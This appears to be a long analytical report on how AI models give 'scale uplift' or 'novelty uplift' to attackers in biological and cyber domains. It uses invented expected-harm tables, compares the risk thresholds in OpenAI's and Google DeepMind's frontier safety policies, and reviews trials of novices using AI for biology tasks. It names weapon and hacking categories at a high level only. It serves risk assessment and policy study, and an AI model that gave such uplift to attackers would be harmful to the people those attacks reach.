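# New attacks or more attackers: novelty uplift and scale uplift in AI catastrophic risk

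## Two ways AI can make attacks worse

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI model than without it. An actor is anyone who might carry out an attack, whether a lone criminal, a gang, a terrorist group or a state. Writers on AI safety mostly use the word for help with deliberate harm, especially biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion, though it can also describe harmless help, such as a chatbot helping a student learn chemistry faster.

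AI gives novelty uplift when it makes possible an attack that no actor could carry out before. It gives scale uplift when it lets more actors run known attacks, or lets each actor run more of them. A single model can give both, but they call for different tests. To test for novelty uplift, a developer has to find out whether the model adds anything to the work of the best specialists, while testing for scale uplift requires finding out how much the model helps beginners. If most of the expected harm comes from one kind of uplift and most of the testing covers the other, a good test result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

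Burglary illustrates these terms. Suppose a man with a set of picks cannot open a common door lock after a week with library books and online videos, but opens it within an hour when a chatbot coaches him. That improvement is his uplift. The books and videos are the baseline, meaning the tools and help he would have had without the model. Scale uplift is when the same coaching teaches ten thousand other people to open that lock, or lets a practised burglar break into five houses a night instead of one. Novelty uplift is when the chatbot works out how to open a vault that no locksmith or thief has ever opened.

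Any measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes uplift studies as systematic comparisons of how well people do a task with a model and with a relevant baseline, such as the internet alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists such studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with other available models can help a developer see what one more release would add. They warn against relying on this comparison, because each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next, which they call a slippery slope. For example,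 if each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before it, each release looks minor, but together they raise that chance by about 60%. An internet-only baseline has the opposite fault, because the uplift measured for the newest model includes help that an attacker could already get from an older one.

### More attacks, and attacks that are new

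Scale uplift has two parts, more actors and more attacks per actor. Which one AI provides depends on the attack's bottleneck, the step or resource that limits how often the attack succeeds. For a person who has never broken into a computer network, the bottleneck is usually skill, so a model that supplies the skill adds an actor. For an established gang, it is more likely to be working hours, so a model that writes its messages or sorts its stolen files lets the gang carry out more attacks.

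For cyberattacks, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reserves the word "uplift" for a model that works alongside a human attacker, making existing attackers more efficient and bringing in new ones. It uses "autonomy" for a model that runs an attack from start to finish, which allows many attacks at once and at great speed. In this report's terms, both are scale uplift if the attack itself is an old one.

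Novelty needs more care, because people call an attack "new" in at least three senses. The first is a new type of attack, with a method that has no precedent. The second is a new instance of a known type. The standard example is the zero-day, a software flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. Attackers have long broken in through unpatched flaws, but each flaw is new, and nobody could use it until somebody found it. A model that finds one therefore gives novelty uplift, but the uplift is modest, since a human researcher might have found the same flaw a month later. If a model finds hundreds of flaws, the main change is that attackers have more flaws of a familiar kind.

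An attack may instead be new only to the person who uses it. A first-time extortionist who runs ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) with a chatbot's help is doing something he could never do before, but plenty of others already could. This is scale uplift, because one more person can now run a known attack. The difference between the two kinds of uplift is easy to miss because "the model lets users do what they could not do before" is true of both the extortionist and the vault-breaker.

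By this definition, an attack also stops being novel once one actor has carried it out and the method is known. Any help for those who copy it is then scale uplift.

### From expanded threats to "increased novelty"

The distinction predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which followed a workshop in Oxford the year before, separated the expansion of existing threats from the introduction of new ones. It attributed the expansion to a few general properties of AI systems. They are often efficient, meaning that once trained they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person. They are often scalable, meaning that they can do the task many more times with more computing power or more copies. They also spread quickly because software is easy to copy. Cheap, widely available systems increase the number of actors who can afford an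 attack, and scalable ones let actors who already had the means attack much more often. When both happen, it becomes worthwhile to attack targets that weren't worth the trouble before.

Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker poses as a friend or colleague and sends a message written for one particular victim. Doing this well takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to pick a target, study the target's contacts and write something plausible. If software does part of that work, more people can attempt it, perhaps without speaking the victim's language, and each can attempt it on a mass scale. Brundage and colleagues added that attackers who expect to stay anonymous and never have to see the victim may be more willing to act, which would also increase the number of attackers.

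For new threats, Brundage and colleagues looked to tasks beyond human ability and to the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. Software might steer every drone in a large swarm, and a speech system could imitate a particular person's voice. A self-driving car could misread an altered image of a stop sign that any driver would still recognise. Not all of these examples pass a strict test of novelty. The drone swarm does, on the argument that no team of people could steer every drone. Voice imitation is more doubtful, because they based the case on the observation that most people cannot mimic a voice convincingly. A few can, and if a gifted mimic could already have made a fraudulent telephone call, software that lets anyone make it gives scale uplift.

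Attackers usually have to trade quantity against quality. Generic phishing reaches millions of people but seldom works, and spear phishing, which is much more effective, takes too much effort to send to everyone. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to ease this trade-off, so attacks could become more frequent and more effective at the same time.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, applied a similar distinction to biology and tied it to two classes of software. He argued that the first, large language models, which learn from text and underlie chatbots, might mainly lower the barriers to existing weapons. They can explain a subject to a non-expert, help with planning, troubleshoot experiments and, in time, direct laboratory work. His example was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. On one hypothesis, its biological weapons programme failed partly because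 its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, a mistake that a chatbot could correct. Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult also failed for other reasons, and that chatbots may be unable to teach some manual laboratory skills. He also noted that if laboratory work merely looks easier, more groups may try it, and one of them may succeed.

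Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced, are trained on biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. In Sandbrink's account, they mainly extend what skilled actors can do, which raises the maximum harm an attack could cause. They might make it possible to create pathogens worse than any found in nature. They might also make biological weapons predictable enough to interest states, some of which had found them of little military use. He considers four combinations of design tools and language models. With neither, only a few actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone give more people existing capabilities, design tools alone increase the harm that already capable people can cause, and both together let many people cause that greater harm.

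Sandbrink described these risks as still largely speculative, and he expected the link between the type of tool and the type of uplift to weaken, as it since has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools on a user's behalf, which opens the tools to less skilled people, although there is little research on how much difference this makes. The number of tools has also grown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined. It is therefore safer to classify each use of a tool by the kind of uplift it gives than to classify the tools.

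OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) named two ways general-purpose models could affect the making of biological threats, "increased access" and "increased novelty", and cited Sandbrink among its sources. Its experiment tested only access, using questions about known threats. Fifty biology experts with doctorates and 50 student-level participants answered the questions, with half of each group randomly assigned to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

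The researchers also scored each answer for innovation, and found low scores with and without the model. This is weak evidence about novelty uplift, because participants could do well with established techniques and the score measured new approaches to the set tasks, not new agents. OpenAI said that it had not tested help with novel threats. It started with access to information about existing threats because it expected that models would probably speed up the search for that information before they could help create new threats. That forecast was sensible for chatbots in 2024, which were best at putting together what people had already written. It applies poorly to biological design tools, because a program can propose new proteins without first being able to teach old methods well.

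### Expected harm as a product of four factors

To compare the two kinds of uplift one needs a common measure, and the usual choice is expected harm, the average harm over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their risk models from four factors: the number of actors who attempt a given type of attack, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplied together, and summed over groups of actors, these give

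**expected harm = Σ (actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success)**

Summing over groups matters because the groups most likely to succeed are often also the ones able to do the most damage, so multiplying averages for the whole population gives too low a figure. Murray and colleagues estimate the factors for attackers who make negligible or no use of AI, then again for attackers with a model. The difference between the two totals is the uplift, measured in units of harm.

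An attack is a chain of steps that all have to work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If three steps succeed 90%, 90% and 5% of the time, each given that the earlier steps have worked, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 4.5%, while one that raises the last step to 50% raises it to about 40%. The value of a model's help therefore depends heavily on which step it improves, and a high score on a test of a single skill is weak evidence of harm unless that skill is the bottleneck.

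Scale uplift increases the number of actors and attempts. It can also raise the chance that a known attack succeeds, so the same number of attempts leads to more completed attacks, often by people who would otherwise have failed. Novelty uplift adds a new term to the sum, for an attack that previously had no chance of success. The new term will often involve few actors and very large damage.

High damage does not always mean an attack is novel, however, because a known attack does more damage when it reaches a richer victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls this "target uplift", alongside "volume uplift" for more attacks and "efficacy uplift" for a better chance of success. Raman and colleagues similarly propose cyber thresholds that cover novel or highly sophisticated attacks and, separately, attacks on previously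 unaffected targets. A hospital that criminals could not break into last year may well experience an old method as a new threat, but this is still scale uplift because the method is not new.

### Two examples with invented numbers

All the figures in the following table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They cover one year, and the table lists the known attacks twice, once without a model and once with it.

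| Invented case | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: known agent, no model | 200 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 deaths | 20,000 deaths |
| Biology: known agent, with model | 200 | 1 | 3% | 10,000 deaths | 60,000 deaths |
| Biology: new agent | 5 | 1 | 2% | 5 million deaths | 500,000 deaths |
| Biology: new agent, lower chance | 5 | 1 | 0.1% | 5 million deaths | 25,000 deaths |
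| Cyber: known attack, no model | 10,000 | 20 | 5% | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| Cyber: known attack, with model | 10,000 | 60 | 5% | $200,000 | $6 billion |
| Cyber: new attack | 3 | 1 | 2% | $50 billion | $3 billion |

In the biological example, 200 groups attempt an attack with a known agent, and the model triples their chance of success. This scale uplift adds 40,000 expected deaths. Five expert groups, each with a 2% chance of making and releasing a new agent, add 500,000, more than twelve times as many. But this result depends on the 2% estimate. If the chance is 0.1%, the new agent adds only 25,000 expected deaths, fewer than scale uplift does. The two effects are equal at 0.16%, and nobody could tell 0.1% from 0.2% for an event that has never happened.

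In the cyber example, 10,000 gangs make 20 attacks each, and the model triples the number of attacks. The chance of success stays at 5%, which assumes that the extra attacks are as good as the old ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease the trade-off between quantity and quality in this way. Scale uplift adds $4 billion. Novelty uplift adds $3 billion, from three actors who each have a 2% chance of carrying out a new $50 billion attack. Scale uplift is therefore slightly larger here, the reverse of the main biological case. A fourth such actor would make the two equal, and a fifth would make novelty uplift larger.

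Errors in the estimate would also be easier to notice for the known biological attack than for the new agent. With the model's help, the known attack would succeed about six times in the year, so a badly wrong estimate would soon come to light. The new agent would most likely not appear at all. If each of the five groups has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A year without a success would be consistent with a 2% chance per group, but also with a 0.1% chance. For known agents, Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the estimates, and six successes a year would be far above it.

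*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts harm as catastrophic if it involves, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. No single known attack in the table reaches either threshold, and even the $50 billion attack causes only half the required financial loss. The new biological agent passes the threshold in one event. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, because it treats a one-in-ten chance of five million deaths as equal to the certain loss of 500,000 people. Those who think the worst outcomes deserve more than proportional weight will rank novelty uplift higher than the table does.

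The two kinds of uplift can also compound. If a model that helped five expert groups develop a new agent later put it within reach of fifty groups, with the same 2% chance for each, expected deaths would rise from 500,000 to five million. This is the case in Sandbrink's scheme where many people can reach the raised ceiling, and the additional 4.5 million expected deaths come from applying scale uplift to the new attack. Which kind of uplift matters more therefore depends on how bad the rare worst attacks can be, how likely they are, and how many actors are in a position to try.

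## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their risk thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models have to decide in advance which kind of uplift calls for stronger safeguards. They do this by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies, which are the levels of model ability that call for those safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels that roughly correspond to scale uplift and novelty uplift, and it treats novelty uplift as more serious. Google DeepMind considers how much harm a model would add and has no separate level for novelty.

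### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI still applied this version when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By then the company had promised, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise the framework to better reflect what future models can do.

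The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm. It reaches the Critical level if there is a real chance that it would create "a qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm unlike any seen before. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes this as the difference between capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and those that could introduce unprecedented ones.

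The definitions for biology and cyber are more specific. A model reaches a level in the table below if it meets any one of that level's conditions. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break in. The last column applies the definitions of scale and novelty uplift and is not part of OpenAI's text.

| Level | What the model can do | Kind of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Scale |
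| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Novelty |
| Biology, Critical | With tools and equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human involvement | Scale if the agent is known, novelty if it is new |
| Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Scale |
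| Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mostly scale |
| Cyber, Critical | Find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human involvement | Mostly scale |
| Cyber, Critical | Devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal | Novelty |

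OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Its example of a highly dangerous new threat is a biological agent comparable to those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top category, which includes smallpox and plague.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and security controls against theft during development. For cyber, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions, before staff use the model on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. But the framework sets out detailed standards only for High. For Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

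This promise is weaker than a halt until the danger has passed, because OpenAI writes the missing standard and judges whether it has met it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text on safeguards generally sets no required level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

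### Where the levels mix scale and novelty

OpenAI's summary suggests that High covers scale uplift and Critical covers novelty uplift. The detailed conditions fit this reading only in part.

The biggest exception in biology is the condition in OpenAI's Critical level that a model can make a threat without human involvement. This condition covers regulated agents, which are already known. A model that can run the equipment to make such an agent adds no new weapon, but the equipment's owner no longer needs any skill, which is an extreme form of scale uplift. OpenAI's stated reason for the biological Critical level does not fit this case, because it refers only to the spread of the ability to create a new threat that could kill millions.

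There is good reason to rank full automation above help for novices, though, because a novice with a helpful chatbot still has to do the laboratory work and may well get it wrong. If the model does the work itself, attackers no longer need skill, and only equipment, materials and motive limit the number of attacks. But this argument is about how many people can attack, and it applies whether or not the agent has a precedent.

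In cyber, the condition on zero-days raises a similar problem, because each flaw is new but the type of attack is old. The High threshold already covers the automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical also requires the model to find flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Suppose one model can break into two of fifty such systems and another can break into forty. The second is much more dangerous and much closer to Critical, yet it may use the same methods as the first. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many".

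In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time. Its summary said that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, which matches the zero-day condition. Although the Critical level is meant for unprecedented threats, Astra apparently reached it largely by being very good at a familiar task, finding and exploiting flaws, and being able to do it across many systems.

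OpenAI's other policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber and biological risks into three tiers, and the upper two reuse most of the wording of High and Critical. But the middle cyber tier, the counterpart of High, covers novelty uplift as well as scale uplift, since its examples include "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws and a greater volume of existing attacks.

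Autonomy describes the Critical level at least as well as novelty does. In three of its four conditions for biology and cyber, the model works with little or no human help, and only the condition on experts rests on novelty alone. Autonomy does not cleanly separate High from Critical either, because a model can reach High in cyber by automating a whole operation. In that case the levels differ by target, which is "reasonably hardened" at High and "hardened" at Critical. A more accurate reading is that the two levels form a scale of severity, on which OpenAI treats novelty, autonomy and the difficulty of the targets as signs of greater danger.

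### What counts as "net new"

OpenAI also considers newness earlier, when it decides which areas to track. Its framework lists five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant abilities, and at least one plausible threat model must lead to severe harm. The harm must also be "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

An outcome is net new if nobody could have brought it about with the tools and resources of about 2021 and without frontier AI. The outcome is defined partly by its scale, the actor and the cost, so scale uplift can make a familiar kind of attack net new. For example, a ransomware attack that a skilled gang could already carry out in 2021 becomes net new if a novice can now do it, if the gang can now do it to a thousand hospitals at once, or if the cost falls from $100,000 to $100.

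"Net new" is therefore much broader than novelty uplift. It mainly excludes harms that people could cause just as easily, cheaply and often without frontier AI. "New" has a narrower meaning in the definition of Critical, where a change of actor or cost is not supposed to be enough. A reader who applied that meaning to "net new" might wrongly conclude that OpenAI ignores the spread of known attacks, which the criterion expressly includes.

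The fixed date avoids the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about, because a model that adds little to its predecessor can still count as High. But like an internet-only baseline, it doesn't show how much one more release would increase the risk. The baseline is also becoming harder to reproduce in experiments, because ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers.

The criterion on immediate or irremediable harm suits a single catastrophe better than an accumulation of smaller losses, so it fits scale uplift less well, at least in cyber. At $200,000 per successful attack, the invented figure used earlier, $200 billion of damage would take a million successful attacks. Those attacks would probably be spread over months or years, giving defenders time to respond. OpenAI tracks cyber anyway, and one can argue that the harm is immediate for each victim.

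OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm, but it can also leave out harm spread across many smaller attacks. Its definition of risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A ransomware campaign that cost 10,000 victims a total of $2 billion could fall outside this part of the definition if each break-in counts as a separate incident.

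### Whether novelty deserves the higher level

One argument for ranking novelty higher is that a new attack arrives before defences against it exist. Health authorities may already have tests, vaccines and plans for a known pathogen, and security companies can recognise known malicious software. They built these defences over years, mostly in response to earlier attacks. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it writes that novel cyber operations "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce". It also notes that society has few safeguards available for new biological agents.

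Novel attacks are also harder to estimate because they have no record. OpenAI sensibly concludes that a developer may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Waiting for evidence would mean waiting for the first catastrophe. The first successful attack also does lasting damage because other people can copy the method, so safeguards that prevent it also prevent the copies.

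However, many known attacks can do as much harm as a few new ones. In the invented cyber example, the extra known attacks added more expected damage than the new one, so a policy that always ranked novelty higher would treat the smaller harm more strictly. Having seen an attack before also helps little once prepared defences reach capacity. A vaccine stockpile sized for one outbreak may not cover five at once, and a firm that helps hospitals recover from ransomware can take on only so many in a week. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it justifies the High cyber level by saying that a greater volume of existing attacks may upset the balance between attack and defence.

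Zero-days are scarce, which gives defenders little practice against them but also limits the total damage. If a model could find them in bulk, the main danger would be their number. That is a good reason, based on scale uplift, to treat the model as Critical.

Uplift with novel agents is also harder to test in practice. Testers can compare a novice's work on a known agent with an established method, but nobody has a reference answer for an agent that does not yet exist. OpenAI has partly made up for this by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

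The case for ranking novelty above scale is stronger in biology than in cyber. A contagious agent multiplies after a single release, and developing a vaccine takes months at best. A software flaw loses much of its value once defenders have seen it used and written a patch, although many organisations are slow to install patches. A cyber attacker therefore usually needs many flaws or many victims to cause very large losses, and both are matters of scale. Even in biology the ranking has exceptions, since an attack with smallpox, a known agent, could be far worse than an attack with most new agents.

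### Google DeepMind's measure of added harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) does not rank the two kinds of uplift. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no protective measures. Despite the similar name, these levels do not correspond to OpenAI's Critical level, because none of them depends on a lack of precedent.

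For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". For cyber, it must give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm at the same scale, but DeepMind does not specify who the attackers are. In both cases DeepMind measures the additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, similar to OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

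This approach has the advantage of adding up harm from different sources. Suppose that "severe" meant 50,000 expected deaths. In the invented biological example, the model's help with a known agent added 40,000 expected deaths, and the new agent added 25,000 on the lower estimate of its chance of success. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 65,000 exceeds it. A policy that tests known and new threats separately could miss this.

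In practice, DeepMind's wording covers scale uplift more readily than novelty uplift. The five groups that might make the new agent are experts, and if they are well funded or work for a state, they are not low to medium resourced actors. The 25,000 deaths attributed to them would then not count towards the total, and the model would stay below the threshold. An attack also counts only if a reference scenario includes it, and it is much harder to write a scenario for a new kind of attack than for one with a history.

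DeepMind's security advice assumes the same kind of attacker. For both levels, it recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which is meant to protect a model against insiders and well-resourced thieves outside government. It doesn't recommend higher security for biology because it thinks the actors likely to gain the most uplift are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the model. That is reasonable if the main danger is a small group using a known agent. The reasoning would fail if the model could help a state programme design a new agent, because the actors with the most to gain would then include some of the world's most skilled software thieves. For cyber, DeepMind accepts that states might want the model, but it expects automated defence and adaptation by society to limit the damage.

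Expected harm is also hard to calculate. DeepMind does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. It relies on expert judgement and on tests that give early warning of dangerous abilities, so outsiders have little to check. OpenAI's conditions are vague in places, but a reader can at least ask whether a model has found zero-days in many well-defended systems.

The two companies differ most in what happens when a model reaches the top level. DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt. It can keep developing the model if it judges the security adequate, and it can release the model once a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, has passed internal review. The review may take into account what other companies' models can do. If a rival has released a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, DeepMind considers that its own release would probably add little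 risk. DeepMind's release decisions can therefore rely on the moving baseline that Raman and colleagues criticised, even though its threshold does not.

OpenAI has a similar exception, with more conditions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

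### A lower level for smaller attacks

Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical Capability Levels and are meant to help spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, updated April 2026). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the tracked level when the help it gives actors with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

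A model at the tracked level needs protective measures, and DeepMind must review the remaining risk before releasing it. The model does not need a safety case, and DeepMind recommends no particular level of security for it. The tracked level is most useful for scale uplift. If chatbots begin to make poorly funded attackers more capable, the early results may well be small, such as a chemical attack that kills a dozen people, and a policy concerned only with severe harm might never have counted them. The tracked level does little for novelty uplift, because it covers the same class of actors and only lowers the amount of harm required.

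DeepMind has not set a tracked level for cyber, where one would arguably be most useful. Criminals already carry out known types of attack in large numbers, and most of these attacks fall well short of a catastrophe. A model could double their number without coming near the Critical Capability Level, and DeepMind has no lower cyber threshold for it to cross.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the tracked levels as an improvement but the new governance section as thin. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This is a more serious problem for DeepMind's thresholds than for OpenAI's, because DeepMind's are based on expected harm and depend heavily on its own estimates.

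### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explicitly distinguishes known from novel weapons in its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company can still add safeguards to a model that is good at hacking, but it has not said in advance what level of skill would require them.

OpenAI and DeepMind have both written cyber thresholds, though there is a reasonable case for leaving cyber out. The ability to find a flaw is as useful to people who patch software as to those who attack it, so restricting capable models may also hold back defenders, and DeepMind expects automated defence to limit the damage. But these are better arguments for mild restrictions at a cyber threshold than for having no threshold.

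After OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company needs to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems, and that this is the whole purpose of such a document. His argument applies more strongly to cyber, where models are already highly capable. Without a threshold, a developer has to decide how much hacking ability is too much after the model is finished, when the commercial pressure to release it is greatest.

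## Known biological threats: trials of what AI gives to novices

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High level for biology rest on the same threat model, in which a person with a basic technical education uses a chatbot to make and release a biological agent that specialists already know how to make. Because the attack is already known, any help the chatbot gives is scale uplift. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that high barriers to entry have kept the number of people with such knowledge small and the chance of misuse low, but that public AI systems now risk turning amateurs into capable attackers.

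This threat model treats skill as the bottleneck. Some of that skill can be written down, but much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. An experienced biologist can see that a sample has gone wrong but may struggle to explain how they can tell. If beginners fail because they lack tacit knowledge, a chatbot trained on every textbook will help them much less than you would expect from its test scores.

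Attackers also face barriers other than skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI can supply some of the resources an attacker lacks. A model may help design an experiment, for instance, but it cannot supply the materials. How much the missing resources matter depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone actors will gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the same information to use. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, can already get past many of the checks that stop outsiders.

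Models have the written knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed with 57 virologists, has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. But specialists wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Researchers have to run an uplift trial to find out what a beginner gains from using a model.

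Two early trials, OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, found no significant benefit from using a model. The RAND exercise tested whether a model helped people write attack plans. Both trials date from 2024 and used chatbots now several generations old, so they are poor guides to current models.

### Four later trials

Researchers have since run larger trials, with better models and harder tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and computer-based problems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a trial in which non-experts wrote a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar task for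 biologists with doctorates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory.

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, which show how far the true effect could plausibly lie from the estimate.

| Trial | Participants | Baseline | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Mainly early to mid-2025 | 4.16 times more accurate with models (2.63 to 6.87) |
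| UK AISI | Non-experts | Internet alone | Frontier models, 2025 or earlier | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Anthropic | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Internet alone | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Significantly better protocols, but an average of 4.3 critical failures in each |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

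The large gains all come from written or computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with technical training and programming experience each worked in only one condition. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. That comparison may favor the novices, who had ample time, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI.

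The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Participants evidently either failed to get the models' best answers or made good answers worse. For a written task, an attacker might therefore do best by copying the model's output. The models' safeguards at the time did little to stop participants from getting information relevant to misuse, as 89.6% reported little difficulty in doing so.

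UK AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the group with a model. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean about 82%. Either would be a large gain, and even the bottom of the interval, 2.8, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and what claims that measurement supports. The British trial measured the quality of written instructions, and it supports the claim that models help non-experts write better ones. As CSIS points out, it did not test production.

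### Better protocols that would still fail

Anthropic set the hardest of the written tasks. Participants had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make and already described in published research. None had worked on biological weapons or defence. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The model group used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals.

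These participants were not novices, so the trial does not directly measure CB-1, which is about people with basic technical backgrounds. It gives some indirect evidence, because if a biologist with a doctorate cannot write a working protocol with the model, a novice probably can't either. None of the 12 participants wrote one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

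Reducing the number of failures doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success, because a protocol with two fatal errors still fails, just as one with four does. The reduction matters if the next model removes the remaining errors, or if the user can find and correct them, which a specialist may be able to do but a beginner usually can't.

The trial was also small, with ten people in each group. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, and those with its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The successor is unlikely to be worse at virology. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and in groups this small a few weak protocols could account for much of the difference. The improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview warrants similar caution, although it is larger and in the expected direction.

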